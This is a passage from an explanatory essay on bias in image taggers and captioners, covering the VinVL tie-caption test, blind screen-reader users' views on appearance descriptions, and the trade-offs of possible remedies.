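The moral version does not depend on labels changing anyone's beliefs. If a company directory listed men by job title and women by hair colour, the women would have a fair complaint before anyone checked whether clients treated them differently. A tagger has no intentions, unlike whoever wrote the directory, but the company that sells it chooses to keep selling it after learning of the pattern. This version seems persuasive for labels that people read, but it is much weaker for scores that stay unseen inside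 a program.

People's reports of feeling harmed support the moral version, but they are a flawed guide to what developers should fix. In another study by Wang, Bai and colleagues, men considered it more harmful when a program wrongly detected things like make-up on men than on women. A developer who followed those reports would focus most on preventing false make-up labels on men, which would reinforce the idea that make-up is shameful for them. The researchers conclude that developers can't use felt harm as their only guide.

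### Whether true labels only report what is visible

The hair calculation on the congressional portraits showed that labels can be true and still biased. This answers an obvious objection to Katzman and colleagues, that photographs show more hair on most women than on most men and a program that mentions it is only reporting what is there. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) tested the same objection in another way, using everyday photographs and VinVL, a system that writes one-sentence captions.

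They started with pictures from COCO in which human annotators had marked a certain object, such as a tie, and checked whether VinVL's caption mentioned it. A tie that fills half the picture is more likely to get a mention than one in the background. The researchers therefore fitted a model that accounts for the size and position of the objects:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *c* × gender

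Here *p* is the chance that the caption mentions the object, and the thousand *x* values describe the sizes and positions of the 500 most common kinds of object. If captions depended only on these sizes and positions, *c* would be about zero. The researchers refitted the model on up to 1,000 random samples of the pictures to see how much *c* varied.

VinVL's output included ties significantly less often when the main person in the picture looked like a woman, and dresses less often when the main person looked like a man. The result for dresses is partly explained by pictures in which someone in the background wore the dress. The result for ties is harder to justify, since the examples include women wearing ties in the foreground. Ties are also more unusual on women than on men, which should make them more worth mentioning.

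Twenty-three kinds of object showed a significant gender difference and 20 showed a difference by skin tone. Both totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because 500 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 25 false positives. The researchers did not fit a model for every kind of object, but many of the 23 gender differences could still be due to chance. The result for ties is still believable because it matches a familiar stereotype and the example pictures support it.

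The claim that programs only report what is visible is false in at least some cases. It also can't justify labels that are judgements, such as attractiveness. Wang, Barocas and colleagues included attractiveness, along with mood and occupation, in a list of concepts that no picture can show.

The reply is partly right. A woman who has spent two hours braiding her hair may want a description to mention the braids, and a man with a plain short cut may not care. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the same labels on every group can erase real differences in people's lives. The tie test is informative because it compares how often captions mention an object that is present, so it doesn't require women and men to dress alike.

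### Who needs appearance labels

A label such as "black hair" can tell a blind person what a person in a portrait looks like. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, which read on-screen content aloud. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, groups that image software often misidentifies.

Eleven of the 25 participants often wondered what people in pictures looked like and argued that blind people should be able to get the same information as sighted people. Some reasons were practical, as for a woman with wavy, frizzy hair who wanted to know whether the models advertising a hair product had hair like hers. Nineteen thought appearance was especially important in conversations about identity, where sighted readers can use a profile picture to judge who is speaking from experience.

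Nearly everyone (24 people) wanted visible details, such as skin tone or hairstyle, instead of a stranger's guess at a person's race or gender. A describer can see "tight curls" but has to infer "Black woman", and that inference may be wrong.

Several participants also worried about too much description. A sighted person may glance past someone's looks, but a screen reader reads every word with the same emphasis, so a description that always starts with skin and hair could make appearance seem more important than it was in the picture. This is the same complaint made about the congressional labels, but here it comes from people who want labels.

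Errors and bias matter more to these users because they often can't check the description. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described one participant, who was neither a woman nor a man, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. When Bennett and colleagues asked about AI descriptions of race, gender and disability, six participants wanted companies to release such descriptions, nine wanted more safeguards first, and ten doubted that the descriptions were appropriate at all.

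The interviews provide limited evidence about appearance labels. Bennett recruited participants through activist groups, so they had probably thought more about bias than most blind people. The questions concerned race, gender and disability, and the study does not report whether participants wanted remarks on strangers' weight or attractiveness. The blind testers who worked with OpenAI asked for descriptions of faces and visible features, which is also different from asking who is attractive.

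Researchers need labels too, though mostly ones that people assign. To find out whether a system mentions women's hair more often than men's, they have to know which pictures show women. Wang, Barocas and colleagues could run their tie test on COCO because earlier researchers had paid people to record the apparent gender of the main person in each picture, but they couldn't run it on their other collection, which lacked such records. Guilbeault and colleagues hired 6,392 people to classify the faces in their pictures. Researchers can keep these labels in a separate file, so they don't need a commercial tagger to show "woman" to everyone.

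### What each remedy would cost

A developer can drop appearance labels, equalise them between groups or provide them only on request. The costs depend on the label.

| Label | Dropping it | Equalising it | Providing it on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black hair" | Blind users lose a detail that some of them want | Men get more hair labels, which may push out others | Readers must know that they can ask |
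| "Attractive" | Little useful information disappears | Nobody can say what the correct rate is | Readers who ask still get a matter of taste presented as a description |
| "Overweight" | Little disappears if "heavy build" remains | Developers need people's measured weights to check accuracy | The software still guesses at a medical category |

Dropping labels is the simplest remedy, and it works best for labels that are judgements. Dropping labels for visible traits would leave blind users dependent on descriptions written by other people, which are scarce. Only 0.1 per cent of pictures on Twitter appeared to have one in 2019. Human descriptions aren't always kinder than machine ones. Wang, Barocas and colleagues searched COCO captions for words known to be demeaning and found them in 58 human-written captions and none of VinVL's, partly because people had written five captions for each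 picture and VinVL only one.

Equalising a label is difficult. If "hairstyle" scores just above the threshold for women and just below it for men with as much hair, the developer could lower the threshold for men only, but the tagger would then have to guess everyone's gender, which Google decided its tagger should not do. Lowering the threshold for everyone would label both groups without guessing gender, but it would also produce longer lists of labels and more mistakes. Retraining the model could bring the scores closer together, but the version of CLIP that researchers had altered to reduce gender bias showed more racial bias than the others in the same audit.

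Providing labels on request fits what participants in Bennett and colleagues' study asked for. Twenty-four of them said people should be able to control how software describes them and to refuse to be analyzed. They suggested that platforms could use details people had already shared in their profiles, such as pronouns, and let readers choose how much description to hear.

A blind reader may want software to describe what a stranger looks like, while the stranger may not want it to describe them at all. Limiting the description to details that any sighted viewer could see seems a fair compromise, since it gives the blind reader no more information than others already have. This limit would allow "short grey hair" but exclude "attractive" and "obese".

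If a platform labels every picture in advance and hides the labels until someone asks, its search and ranking programs can still use them. The platform could prevent this by producing each description only when a reader asks and then deleting it, but each request would take longer and use more computing power.

None of these changes would affect a filter whose scores users never see. To reduce unequal treatment by filters, someone has to compare how often they restrict harmless pictures of women and men, and outsiders need access to do this. During The Guardian's investigation, the button that let anyone upload a picture and see its score disappeared from Microsoft's public demonstration page. After that, testers had to create an account and write code.
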